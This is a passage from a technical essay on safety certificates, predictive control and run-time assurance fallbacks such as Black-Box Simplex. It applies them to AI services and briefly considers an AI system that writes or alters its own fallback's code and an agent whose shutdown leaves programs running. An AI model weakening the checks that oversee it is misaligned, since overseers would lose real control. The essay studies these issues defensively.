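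The feasible sets may also never stop shrinking. In the doubling system they shrink forever, and no window is long enough to guarantee that the next certificate can be issued. For example, a ten-step check passes a plan that moves the error from 1, where the controller could have held it forever, to 1.001, but the next ten-step check fails.

A similar question arises in bounded model checking, which searches for a violation among all runs of a program or circuit up to some number of steps. A *completeness threshold* is a number of steps such that if no violation occurs within it, none ever will. When the number of states is finite, a threshold always exists, because a run with more steps than there are states must visit some state twice and so contains a loop. The same argument applies to $N_0$, because a safe plan of that length contains a loop that the controller can follow forever.

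The number of steps a check must cover can be very large. A circuit with 40 bits of memory can be in about a trillion states. If it only counts up from zero, one step at a time, and fails on reaching its maximum, every check of less than about a trillion steps will find nothing wrong. Many real systems need far shorter checks, but someone has to prove this for each system. Grüne calls the corresponding condition for predictive controllers difficult to verify.

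### Relying on the controller's objective

Boccia and colleagues prove that a long window can also work when $N_0$ is unknown or doesn't exist, if the controller's objective drives the system toward the target. Their theorem assumes that the system is linear and some feedback rule can stabilise it, that the limits on states and inputs form a bounded convex set with the target strictly inside it, and that the controller minimises a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the target.

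The theorem guarantees that, for any closed region strictly inside the viability kernel and every sufficiently long window, the controller can start anywhere in the region, never run out of plans, and eventually settle at its target. This works because every step away from the target adds a penalty, so over a long window the plan with the lowest total penalty has to come close to the target at some point, and safe continuations exist there. This neighbourhood of the target is in effect a terminal set that the penalty leads the controller into. Grüne notes that an argument of this type requires such a neighbourhood to exist but does not require anyone to know it.

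How long the window has to be depends on a number $\beta$, a bound on how many times larger the penalty for the whole window can be than the least possible penalty for the present step. One of the conditions in the theorem is

$$\beta^2 \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)^{N} < 1$$

For $\beta = 10$ this requires 44 steps, and for $\beta = 100$ it requires 917. These figures are cautious, and shorter windows often work in practice. But $\beta$ rises with the total penalty from the worst starting state the engineers want to cover, and this total can grow without limit near the edge of the kernel. In the doubling system, a controller can hold an error of exactly 1 but never reduce it, so it incurs the same penalty at every step. Boccia and colleagues warn that the required window may grow rapidly as the starting state approaches the kernel's boundary. The controller that left the kernel in the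 previous section had a penalty of this type, but it started at the boundary and planned only one step ahead.

In *Recursive feasibility of continuous-time model predictive control without stabilising constraints*, Esterhuizen, Worthmann and Streif (2020) extend the approach to continuous-time nonlinear systems and give an explicit formula for the window. They note that its constants are generally not easy to find for a nonlinear system.

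The theorem's protection comes from the penalty, so it is a poor fit for untrusted systems. A terminal set rules out bad plans from any planner. Here, the check alone would still pass plans that lead to dead ends, and the controller avoids them only because they incur a higher penalty. The theorem therefore gives no protection when an AI system optimises something else or has a real objective that nobody can state.

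### Searching for plans that lead nowhere

Engineers can test a controller that wasn't designed to be recursively feasible by looking for a counterexample. Johan Löfberg's *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) presents a test that searches for a starting state from which the controller finds a plan and carries out the first step, but then has no feasible plan. For a linear system, the search either finds such a state or proves that none exists.

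The difficult part is expressing "no plan is left" in a form an optimiser can use, because this seems to require checking every possible plan. Löfberg uses Farkas' lemma, which states that a set of linear inequalities either has a solution or can be combined, with suitable weights, into a contradiction such as $0 \le -1$. The optimiser can therefore search for a state together with weights that prove no plan exists from that state.

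The controller chooses its plan by optimisation, so the search for a counterexample places one optimisation problem inside another. Large bilevel problems of this kind are hard to solve completely, and an unfinished search that has found no counterexample proves nothing. The result also applies only to the controller tested, so changing the objective or the window means running the test again. Still, Löfberg's test suits renewal because it checks whether any plan the controller would choose could leave it unable to continue, while a verifier usually checks whether the current plan is safe.

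### What the success of simpler controllers shows

A control engineer might object that this much caution is unnecessary. Most predictive controllers in industry have no terminal set, which Esterhuizen and colleagues attribute to the fact that leaving it out is simpler and takes less computation. If such controllers have run plants for decades without getting stuck, perhaps an AI system could also run on renewed certificates without a terminal set.

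This record is good evidence that engineers can often do without writing down an invariant set. A plant whose controller can keep finding plans forever is still moving within such a set, even if nobody has identified it, so the record doesn't show that the set itself is unnecessary. The record also comes from favourable conditions. The typical controller holds a process near a known operating point, with an objective that penalises straying from it, which is the situation that Boccia and colleagues' theorem covers.

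Industrial controllers can also use slack variables, though these are less suitable for safety certificates. A slack variable lets the controller exceed a limit at a penalty, so the controller can always find some plan. In *Robust MPC infeasible from Dr. Lofberg's example for extreme realizations*, a thread on an optimisation toolbox's user forum, Keller (2020) asked why a controller could not find a plan under extreme disturbances. Löfberg replied that nothing in the method ensured recursive feasibility, and that getting it would take much more, or else "simple standard stuff such as slacks".

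*Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) deals with linear systems whose disturbances have no maximum size, so a large enough one can push the system past any limit. It restores recursive feasibility by relaxing the constraints, which may be hard to avoid with such disturbances.

In a chemical plant, exceeding a temperature target by one degree for a minute may do very little harm, while a controller that stopped working would do much more. A safety certificate is different because its value comes from the limit it guarantees. If the verifier relaxes the specification whenever it can't find a proof, it can renew the certificate forever, but the later certificates will no longer guarantee what people relied on when they approved the system.

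As a compromise, Grieder and colleagues design a controller without a terminal set, then repeatedly delete the states from which it would leave the feasible set. The remaining states form a set that is invariant under that controller. If this set is smaller than the largest possible invariant set, they lengthen the window and try again. In their 80 test cases, the window was on average 72% shorter than with a method that guarantees the same safe region by design, and performance fell by only 0.06%.

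But all those systems had two or three state variables. The researchers gave up on larger ones because with four variables the controller's rule could easily split into more than 10,000 regions, and the calculations ran into numerical trouble. Wafo Wembe and Saoud developed their method partly to avoid this growth as variables are added, and they tried it on a truck with trailers, though still with a linear model. A grid controller that returns its reserves to a fixed level every night might be similar enough to these systems for the methods to help. For an AI agent doing open-ended tasks, nobody has yet specified a resting state that could serve as the terminal set, and the agent's objective gives no reason to expect that it would return to one.

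## What happens when no new certificate can be issued

A terminal set guarantees that a next certificate exists, but not that the verifier will find it in time. The search may run past its deadline, the planner may propose only bad plans, or the software may crash. Systems without a terminal set can also reach states from which no certificate exists. In all these cases the fallback has to take over, and people's safety then depends on how good the fallback is.

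### What a fallback changes

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this rescue to introduce *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor watches a controller that nobody has fully verified and overrides it when its commands become dangerous.

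The automatic system only had to work out whether its own manoeuvre would still clear the ground, and to take over while that manoeuvre would still work. Nobody had to prove anything about the pilot. A verifier can treat an AI controller the same way. It only needs to show that the system stays in states from which the fallback can still succeed, not that everything the main controller might do is safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this check gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller.

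But a weak fallback restricts the main system. The car in the earlier examples needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s if it brakes at 5 m/s². If its fallback can brake only half as hard, the car needs 80 m, and the monitor has to take over twice as far from the obstacle.

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*. It combines an unverified advanced controller, which does the useful work, with a simpler baseline controller that engineers have proved safe. A decision module, also verified, switches from one to the other. The difficulty is in proving the baseline controller safe. According to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, engineers can compute a suitable baseline controller and switching rule when the system and its limits are linear, but no direct method exists for nonlinear ones. ("CPS"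 stands for cyber-physical systems.)

### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues' design verifies individual plans while the system is running, so the baseline controller does not need to be verified in advance.

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller builds a candidate plan that starts with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks the candidate against a model of the system. If the candidate passes, it replaces the plan stored at the previous step. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
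4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it.

Suppose the car's advanced controller always proposes holding 20 m/s, and the baseline controller always brakes fully. At a gap of 75 m, the candidate plan is to hold speed for one second and then brake. This would stop the car 15 m short of the obstacle, so the plan passes and the car drives on until the gap is 55 m. The next candidate would start braking at 35 m, which is too late. The module rejects it and carries out the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake now, and the car stops 15 m short of the obstacle. Under the one-second certificates described earlier, the same car at the same gap drove on and crashed.

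The safety theorem has two conditions. The initial stored plan must be permanently safe, and the decision module must accept only permanently safe plans. If both hold, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at some step. The module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan. The system then carries out the plan's first command, and the rest of a permanently safe plan is permanently safe from the next state. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at the next step and at every step after that.

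A module that rejected every candidate would also satisfy the theorem, but the system could then only follow its first plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the advanced controller keeps full control. The advanced controller must propose only commands from which recovery is possible, the baseline controller must find a permanently safe plan whenever one exists that starts with the proposed command, and the module must accept every such plan. If a component does not meet its requirement, the system performs less well but remains safe.

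The researchers tested the design in two sets of simulations. In the first, robots start on a circle with a radius of 10 units and cross to the opposite side, and any two that come within 1.7 units of each other count as colliding. The researchers deliberately cut both controllers' computations short to make them unreliable. In a run with seven robots, the baseline controller proposed crossing paths at step 11. The module rejected them, and the robots followed the stored plan and avoided a collision. In a run with twelve robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

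In the second set, F-16s fly towards the centre of a large circle. The baseline controller consists of neural networks that approximate an existing collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. The module has to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. The table gives the shortest distance between any two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- |
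| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they sent the aircraft on much wider detours. The fifteen aircraft together have 240 state variables, whereas Grieder and colleagues' method for finding invariant sets had difficulty with four variables. Checking one plan is much easier than describing every safe state, because the module only has to simulate one course of events. If the model includes uncertainty, the module has to track all the states the system might reach, but for seven robots this took only about two milliseconds.

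The F-16 results test the switching logic but not the model's accuracy. The module checked each plan with the same deterministic equations that were used to simulate the flight, so its predictions had to match the outcome.

### Why the stored plan must be permanently safe

The induction would fail if the stored plan were safe only for a limited time. Each step uses up one command from the plan, so if the module keeps rejecting new candidates, the plan runs out and the system may have no safe way to continue.

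For example, at a gap of 55 m, a plan to hold speed for one second and then brake for one second would pass a check that covers only the next two seconds. The car would then be 17.5 m from the obstacle but still need 22.5 m to stop.

Showing that a plan is permanently safe requires an argument about what happens after its last command. In the robot study, the last command is zero acceleration, so the robots coast in straight lines forever. The module accepts the plan if the paths ahead of them don't cross. In the F-16 study, the plan must end with the wings nearly level, after the distance between every pair of aircraft has grown for several seconds. If the aircraft then fly straight on, they keep moving apart.

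As described, the robot test is too weak. Two robots heading towards each other on parallel tracks one unit apart would pass it because their paths never cross, but they would come well within 1.7 units of each other. The baseline controller is unlikely to propose such a plan, since it sends the robots outwards from the circle. But the theorem is supposed to hold whatever the controllers propose, so the test has to reject such plans.

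The F-16 argument has a different gap, which is that its checks leave out fuel. The initial stored plan is for the aircraft to fly in circles forever. This is permanently safe in the model, but a real F-16 could do it for a few hours at most. Hobbs and colleagues do include fuel in an example with two spacecraft. One of them can coast on a natural orbit around the other without using its engines, so it could wait there indefinitely, at least in their model.

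Mehmood and colleagues suggest circling as a way to give people time to intervene, and an hour may be plenty for that. Circling that is safe only for a limited time is therefore reasonable if something else can take over before the fuel runs out. But the aircraft still need somewhere to land, and in general a series of temporary fallbacks has to end in one that can last.

Ammann argued that, with a backup controller available, the verifier needs to look only about two steps ahead. She is right about the main controller. Black-Box Simplex considers just one of the main controller's commands at a time, which helps a great deal when that controller is an AI system whose behaviour is hard to predict.

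But the verifier also has to check whether the backup could recover from the state that this command leads to, which means predicting the whole recovery. For the car, that is one second of cruising and four of braking, after which the stationary car can stay where it is. The check can be shorter if engineers have already computed the set of states from which the backup succeeds, because the verifier then only has to predict the next state and check whether it is in the set. That set is an invariant set, though, so the engineers have done the long-range work in advance.

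Hobbs and colleagues also describe designs that simulate a rescue only until it reaches a precomputed set, and warn that predictions are less accurate for longer simulated rescues. Two steps are therefore enough only where the backup is already known to be permanently safe. This doesn't show that short-range guarantees would be enough on their own.

### Fail-safe trajectories on the road

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, tested a similar design in a real car. The car's ordinary planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The verifier then predicts everything they could legally do and finds the last moment when the car could still avoid a collision. It adds an emergency trajectory that starts at that moment and ends in an invariably safe set, for example at a standstill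 in a suitable place.

The car may follow only trajectories that include such an ending. If the verifier can't approve a new trajectory, the car continues on the old one, including its emergency ending. The proof is again by induction, starting from the car standing still.

A BMW avoided a collision in all 127 driving experiments, which used foam dummies and simulated traffic. One experiment replaced the planner with a malicious one that picked random speeds and swerved from side to side. It accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards a dummy car without reacting to the dummy. The emergency trajectory took over after seven seconds and stopped the BMW directly in front of the dummy. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

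To find out how often the fallback would take over in ordinary traffic, they also recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km route near Munich and later ran the verifier on the recordings. On the trip with the most interventions, the verifier failed in 101 of 6,157 attempts, or 1.64%.

Pek and Althoff examined each failure by hand. In 47 cases the situation was unsafe, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The other 54 were false alarms. Most of these occurred because the model did not include right-of-way rules, and others because the optimisation software failed. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

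More than half of the refusals thus came from the verifier's limitations and not from any danger. This is tolerable in a car because slowing down briefly does little harm. If every refusal shut down a hospital's computer system, the staff would soon look for ways round the verifier. With this risk in mind, the designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

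*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in critical situations recorded in real traffic, the verifier allowed only safe trajectories, even when the planner ignored all other road users. The recordings can't show how the driver behind would have reacted to the car's extra braking. The guarantee, which the paper calls "legal safety", also covers only legal behaviour by others, as in the team's earlier work on invariably safe sets.

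### Using the rest of an old certificate

*Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (Asadi and Sharma, 2026) applies the same idea to a predictive controller that saves computing time by planning with a simplified model. Each certified plan covers $N$ steps and ends in a terminal set. If a later search finds no new plan, the controller follows the unused part of the old one for up to $N$ steps, then switches to the terminal controller.

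They prove that a single certificate at the start is enough to keep the system safe forever, even if every later search fails. The theorem for Black-Box Simplex has the same consequence, because it assumes only one permanently safe plan at the beginning. Safety in these designs therefore does not depend on renewal. A new certificate allows the system to do something more useful than follow its fallback, and a refusal reduces only performance. A scheme that needs the next renewal to succeed to stay safe lacks this protection.

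In a simulated system with 160 state variables and a six-step window, a one-variable model was good enough for performance, but the certified controller needed models with up to 32 variables near the safety limit. A controller that used only the one-variable model, without certification, repeatedly crossed the limit.

The proof assumes that the real system behaves exactly as the full model predicts, with no disturbances. This assumption is especially strong for a stored plan, because the plan is a list of commands chosen for states the system was expected to reach, and small errors can build up while the system follows it. In practice the plan would need protection like the tube in Wabersich and Zeilinger's method.

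### When shutdown is safe for an AI service

Shutting down an AI service counts as a safe state only if its surroundings continue to meet the specification without it. A car that has stopped in a safe place can usually stay there, but an AI service's surroundings keep changing after it is switched off.

If no new certificate can be issued for an AI system that suggests films, its operators can safely switch it off. If they switch off a system that runs a power grid, demand for electricity still rises in the morning, so people or a simpler controller must already be in charge. An AI agent that carries out tasks for a company is a less obvious case. Turning it off may leave a database half converted, or programs that it started on other machines may keep running. A certified plan for shutting down such an agent would have to ensure that each task is completed, reversed or handed over to someone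 else.

The fallback must also not depend on whatever has failed. The F-16 system rolls the aircraft upright before pulling up, so a fault in its navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Under its requirements, the system must therefore not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the two controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one of them can't disable the decision module.

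In AI services, this independence can fail in many ways. The main system and its fallback may share a cloud provider or a data feed, or the AI system may have written the fallback's code. If the AI system can change the fallback's settings, a proof that ignores this possibility provides little assurance.

The stored plan and new candidates may also depend on the same world model. In Black-Box Simplex, the decision module checks both with the same model. If renewal fails because the search ran out of time, the stored plan is still good. If it fails because a monitor has found the model to be wrong, the proof behind the stored plan is in doubt too. The fallback for that case should rely on as few of the model's assumptions as possible.

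### Leaving time for the handover

Black-Box Simplex can switch to its stored plan within one step, but an organisation that relies on an AI service needs longer to switch to a fallback. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to assign beds and staff, under certificates with a 30-day window. Verification takes 10 days, and returning to manual scheduling takes 7.

The current certificate expires on day 30. If the verifier is going to refuse a new one, the hospitals must know by day 23, so checking has to start on day 13. The new certificate would cover day 30 to day 60, so on day 13 the verifier must predict events up to 47 days ahead.

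For the first 17 of those days, the AI system is still working under the old certificate, so nobody knows exactly what state the hospitals will be in when the new certificate begins. The verifier could prove its claim for a range of starting states, and staff could confirm on day 30 that the actual state is within that range. If it isn't, they have no time left for the handover.

The look-ahead is the window plus the time for verification and handover, which together take 17 days. A 7-day window therefore still needs a look-ahead of 24 days, and no window can bring it below 17. If the window is shorter than 17 days, checking for one certificate must also start before the previous one comes into force.

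This reduces the benefit that Dalrymple and colleagues expect from short windows. Suppose the world model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong on any day. Their formula gives a 99.3% chance that it stays correct for 7 days, but only 97.6% for 24 days.

The calculation also assumes that handover takes 7 days. If it takes 14 because the staff are out of practice, manual scheduling won't be ready until day 37. The hospitals would then have to choose between a week without a valid certificate and a week without a working schedule.

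### Fallbacks that fall out of use

A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* provides evidence that people can lose this kind of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for finding polyps, growths in the bowel, in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

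Before the introduction of AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors were still doing some examinations without AI, so if AI caused the decline, it did so even though they had not stopped practising unaided.

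The study is observational, however, and can't establish that AI was the cause, because something else may have changed at the centres during those months, such as the workload or the mix of patients. It covers a small group of experienced doctors in one country and doesn't show whether the decline would continue or whether practice would reverse it. The size of the effect could differ for other skills, so the hospital group could not use it to estimate how long its own handover would take. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a fallback works as well as it did when someone approved it.

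Loss of skill can also create a dead end. The AI system may schedule beds perfectly for years, and every certificate may be true, while the people who could do the job without it retire. At some point the hospitals can no longer return to manual scheduling within 7 days, even though the service performs as well as before. A whole society can become dependent in a similar way, and one organisation's precautions may not be enough to prevent it.

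The staff's ability to take over is therefore part of the system's state, and the verifier must measure it. The hospital group could schedule by hand in one hospital for a few days during each window, and record how long the change took and how many errors occurred. If the handover took 9 days instead of 7, the next check would have to start on day 11. These drills would cost money and probably make scheduling worse while they lasted, so managers would be tempted to drop them after a few years in which no certificate was refused.

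## How risk adds up over a long series of certificates

Most certificates in the examples so far rule out a violation completely, at least within their world model. The certificates Dalrymple and colleagues want would usually allow a small chance of violation in each window. These chances add up, so a series of certificates that each look strict can leave a large total risk.

Suppose each certificate limits the chance of a violation in its window to $\varepsilon$. A system that has come through the earlier windows safely then has at least a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of coming through the next one. Multiplying these chances over $n$ windows gives the *product bound*, which has the same form as Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for errors in the world model:

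$$\Pr[\text{no violation in } n \text{ windows}] \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The *union bound* is simpler, because it just adds up the risks:

$$\Pr[\text{at least one violation in } n \text{ windows}] \le n\varepsilon$$

The union bound is never stronger than the other bound, but the two are nearly equal when $n\varepsilon$ is small. With a risk of 0.1% per window, the bounds guarantee the following chances of getting through the whole series.

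| Windows | Product bound | Union bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 520 | 59.4% | 48.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0% |

These are minimum figures, and the system may be much safer. For instance, the 0.1% might be the chance that the software has a flaw that would cause an accident in the first week. A system that survives that week doesn't have the flaw, so its total risk stays at 0.1% however long it runs. But unless somebody can show that the later windows are safer, the guaranteed probability of safety keeps falling.

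### Risk from the state the system has reached

Neither bound requires the windows to be independent. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) proves a union bound for a predictive controller whose planning windows overlap. Both bounds do require each certificate's risk limit to hold given everything that happened before its window opens, including the state that earlier windows produced.

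Averaging risk over possible starting states can understate the risk over a series of certificates. Suppose an electricity grid has a 10% weekly risk of a blackout when its reserves are low and no risk otherwise. If reserves are low in 1% of the starting states the verifier considers, the average risk is 0.1%. But if the controller saves money by running the reserves down and keeping them low, every later week has a 10% risk. The chance of ten such weeks without a blackout is about 35%, compared with the 99% calculated from the average. An average is enough only if the verifier takes it over the states the series actually reaches, which depend on what the controller does.

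A guarantee for the whole series has a different weakness, because it holds only on average once a mission is under way. Suppose a controller starts a mission with a 99% chance of finishing it safely. In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, Wang and Gros (2021) prove that the chance of finishing safely, averaged over the missions that are still safe halfway through, is at least 99%. They point out that it can be much lower in a particular mission.

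For example, a grid that relies on hydropower might have a 1% risk of a blackout over the coming year. In nine years out of ten, the reservoirs are full by midsummer and the remaining risk is zero, but in the tenth, a drought raises it to 10%. The original figure of 1% was correct, but it is of little use to the operators in a drought year, and they can't get a new certificate with a 1% limit.

### Dividing up a risk budget

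Suppose people accept a total risk of 1% over ten years of weekly certificates. Dividing that equally among the 520 windows allows each about 0.002%, or one chance in 52,000. The product bound gives almost the same figure. Wang and Gros derive the same rule for the individual steps of a mission and note that the probability required at each step approaches 1 very quickly as the mission gets longer.

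They propose a more flexible risk budget for controllers that replan. At each step, the controller calculates the probability that its old plan will finish the mission safely from the present state. The new plan must achieve at least a set fraction of that probability. The probability that the whole mission is safe is then at least the first plan's probability multiplied by all these fractions. If the first plan is 99.5% safe and the target is 99%, all the replanning together can lower the guaranteed probability by about half a percentage point.

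The old plan always satisfies this rule, so the controller never runs out of permitted plans. But every plan has to extend to the end of the mission, so the method has to start with one long certificate. It would also allow a risk of about 10% in the drought year, because it compares a new plan with the old one and not with a fixed limit.

An unlimited series can't give every window an equal share of the risk, because any fixed share eventually adds up to more than 1%. The shares have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If they are proportional to $1/n^2$ and add up to 1%, the first window is allowed a risk of 0.61%, but the 520th is allowed only about 2 in 100 million.

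The system may eventually be unable to meet this standard even though it has not got worse. Suppose its hardware has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous fault each week. The allowance falls below that level in week 78, so no verifier can truthfully issue the certificate. A different formula could postpone this, but any allowances with a finite sum must eventually fall below one in a million.

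### Why a constant risk leads to eventual failure

If every window has at least a fixed chance $c > 0$ of a violation, whatever happened in earlier windows, then the chance of getting through $n$ windows without one is at most $(1-c)^n$. This approaches zero as $n$ grows, so a violation is certain to happen eventually. A certificate alone doesn't imply this, because it gives only an upper bound on the risk and the argument requires a lower bound.

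*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) gives an example in which a number changes at each step by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and counts as safe between −1 and 1. When the number starts within 0.25 of zero, a standard verification method proves that it has at least an 82.75% chance of staying safe for ten steps. The true chance is above 98%, so most of the 17.25% risk in this certificate is the method's overestimate.

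But some of the risk is real. Even if the number starts a ten-step window at exactly zero, the safest place, it has about a 0.16% chance of being outside the limits at the end. Its chance of staying within the limits through 1,000 such windows is therefore at most about 21%, and its chance of staying within them forever is zero.

Laurenti and Lahijanian note that over an unlimited time, either the safe region contains a smaller region that the system never leaves, or the probability of staying safe is zero. In the first case, the probability of permanent safety is the chance of reaching the smaller region without a violation on the way.

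Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that some starting state has a positive chance of permanent safety if and only if the safe region contains an invariant set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. The result requires continuous dynamics and a bounded, closed safe region. The disturbances at different steps must also be independent, follow the same distribution and stay within a known range, every part of which they can reach.

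Even a one-in-a-million chance of permanent safety requires an invariant set to exist. Allowing a little risk in each window lets the system start outside that set, but the set must still exist. To build their certificates, Wu and colleagues first compute an invariant set. They then use recorded disturbances to show that the system will probably reach the set safely within a fixed number of steps, and all the risk comes before it gets there.

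Disturbances that die away are a kind of exception. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, add up the probabilities that the first violation happens at step 1, at step 2 and so on. A system meets a limit on its risk over all time exactly when this sum is below the limit. They show that a system can meet such a limit even when these disturbances have no maximum size.

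Suppose a controller reduces the expected squared distance from its target by 10% at every step, and the system is safe within 10 units of the target. If the system starts 0.3 units away, the formula limits the total risk over all time to 0.9%. This works if the disturbances get weaker over time or as the system gets closer to the target. Some mechanical systems might meet this condition, but a power grid doesn't, because it faces new storms every winter.

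A series of probabilistic certificates therefore never quite matches the protection of invariance. If the risk per window never falls below some positive minimum, failure is eventually certain. If the risks allowed in each window add up to a finite total, the certificates still allow some risk overall, whereas invariance allows none within the same world model.

The eventual violation may take a very long time to happen. If the chance of a violation is one in a million per week, the average wait is about 19,000 years. Most people would consider that excellent for a blackout. It is less reassuring when the violation would be irreversible, or when thousands of similar systems are running at once, because the union bound adds up risks across systems as well as across weeks.

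### Dead ends created by a risk limit

In the dead-end states described earlier, harm is certain. A limit on risk creates another kind of dead end, in which harm is still avoidable but no permitted action remains.

Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply under weekly certificates that each allow at most a 1% risk of the supply failing. The town has two spare pumps. Running at full load for a week wears one out. A week of repairs restores one but reduces capacity during that time.

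| State | Action | Risk this week | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: two spare pumps | Full load | 0.2% | B |
| A: two spare pumps | Repairs | 0.6% | A |
| B: one spare pump | Full load | 0.8% | C |
| B: one spare pump | Repairs | 3% | A |
| C: no spare pumps | Full load | 5% | C |
| C: no spare pumps | Repairs | 8% | B |

Starting in state A, the system runs at full load for two weeks. Both certificates are true, and both risks are below 1%. The system is then in state C, where even the less risky action has a risk of 5%, so the verifier has to refuse. The first week made this outcome unavoidable because it took the system to state B, where the only action permitted under this limit leads to C.

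Choosing the least risky action each week doesn't help, because the least risky action in state A is to run at full load. The limit can also do harm, because it forbids repairs in state B, which have a risk of 3% and would return the system to safety. If the system stays within the limit and goes on to C, getting back to A takes two weeks of repairs. The total risk, including the week at full load, is then about 11.5%.

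Laurenti and Lahijanian describe how to find the lowest achievable risk over several windows. Their method works backwards from the last window, choosing in each state the action with the lowest risk over all the remaining time. Over two weeks, this risk is 0.8% from A and 3.2% from B, so a two-week certificate with a 2% limit would exclude B.

A check with a longer window would still approve a plan to run at full load for two weeks from A, because the total risk is just under 1%. The system could follow this plan for a week and then be refused a new certificate in B. As with the braking car, a longer window helps only if the check also covers the states the plan leads to.

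Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, define sets that have no such dead ends. From every state in such a set, some policy keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with at least the required probability. If the system is still inside when the window ends, a new certificate is available. They find these sets by repeatedly deleting states, as in the method for finding the viability kernel, but they delete the states that fail the probability requirement.

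In the water example, the first round deletes C. The second deletes B, because running at full load now leads outside the set and repairs are too risky. Only A is left, with repairs every week. The operators can renew that certificate indefinitely without reaching a dead end, but a weekly risk of 0.6% gives a 96% chance of at least one failure in ten years, which is far too high.

*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* takes a different approach to the same problem.

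The controller in this 2021 paper looks only a short way ahead, but it must never let the long-term probability of safety fall. Such a rule would count the move from A to B as a loss, even though the risk that week is small. To apply it, someone has to estimate the long-term probability of safety from each state, the kind of calculation that short windows were supposed to avoid.

### One tube for the whole plan

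Calafiore's controller shows how much careful statistics can reduce this problem. Like the supervised controller of Wabersich and Zeilinger, it keeps a linear system inside a tube around its plan. Designers often set a separate safety margin for each step and each limit, then add the risks with the union bound. This makes the margins larger than necessary when one disturbance breaks several limits at once, because the sum counts that disturbance several times.

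Calafiore instead records complete runs of prediction errors, each as long as a planning window, and fits one tube to them. A run that leaves the tube counts as one failure, however many limits it breaks. In the simplest version, the tube covers all the recorded runs. With 459 independent runs, engineers can be 99% confident that a new run has at most a 1% chance of leaving the tube.

The same tube supports renewal, because if the controller has a plan now and the next error stays within the tube, it will also have a plan at the next step. The chance that the error leaves the tube therefore limits both the risk of a violation and the risk of having no new plan.

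By the union bound, the total risk over $T$ renewals is at most $T$ times the risk of a single renewal. Calafiore removed the need for this bound within each window, but not between windows. To keep the total risk at 1% over 520 renewals with the same confidence, engineers would need about 239,000 recorded runs. If each run lasted a week, that would be about 4,600 years of data, so they would have to collect it from many systems at once or from a simulator they trust.

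Calafiore states that this does not guarantee safety over an unlimited time unless the designers add a robust backup. The backup needs an invariant set and a controller that keeps the system inside it under every disturbance up to a known maximum. The main controller may then take only actions that are certain to keep the system in this set. If an error leaves the tube, the backup takes over permanently or until engineers recertify the system.

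With the backup, the factor $T$ no longer applies to safety. Leaving the tube reduces performance, but the system can leave any number of times without a safety violation. If engineers have only estimated the maximum disturbance from data, however, the backup has a risk of its own, and that risk also adds up with use.

Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, use a similar rule for motorway driving. Their car follows a plan with some risk only if a fail-safe trajectory will still exist after the next step.

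### Relaxing the limits to keep going

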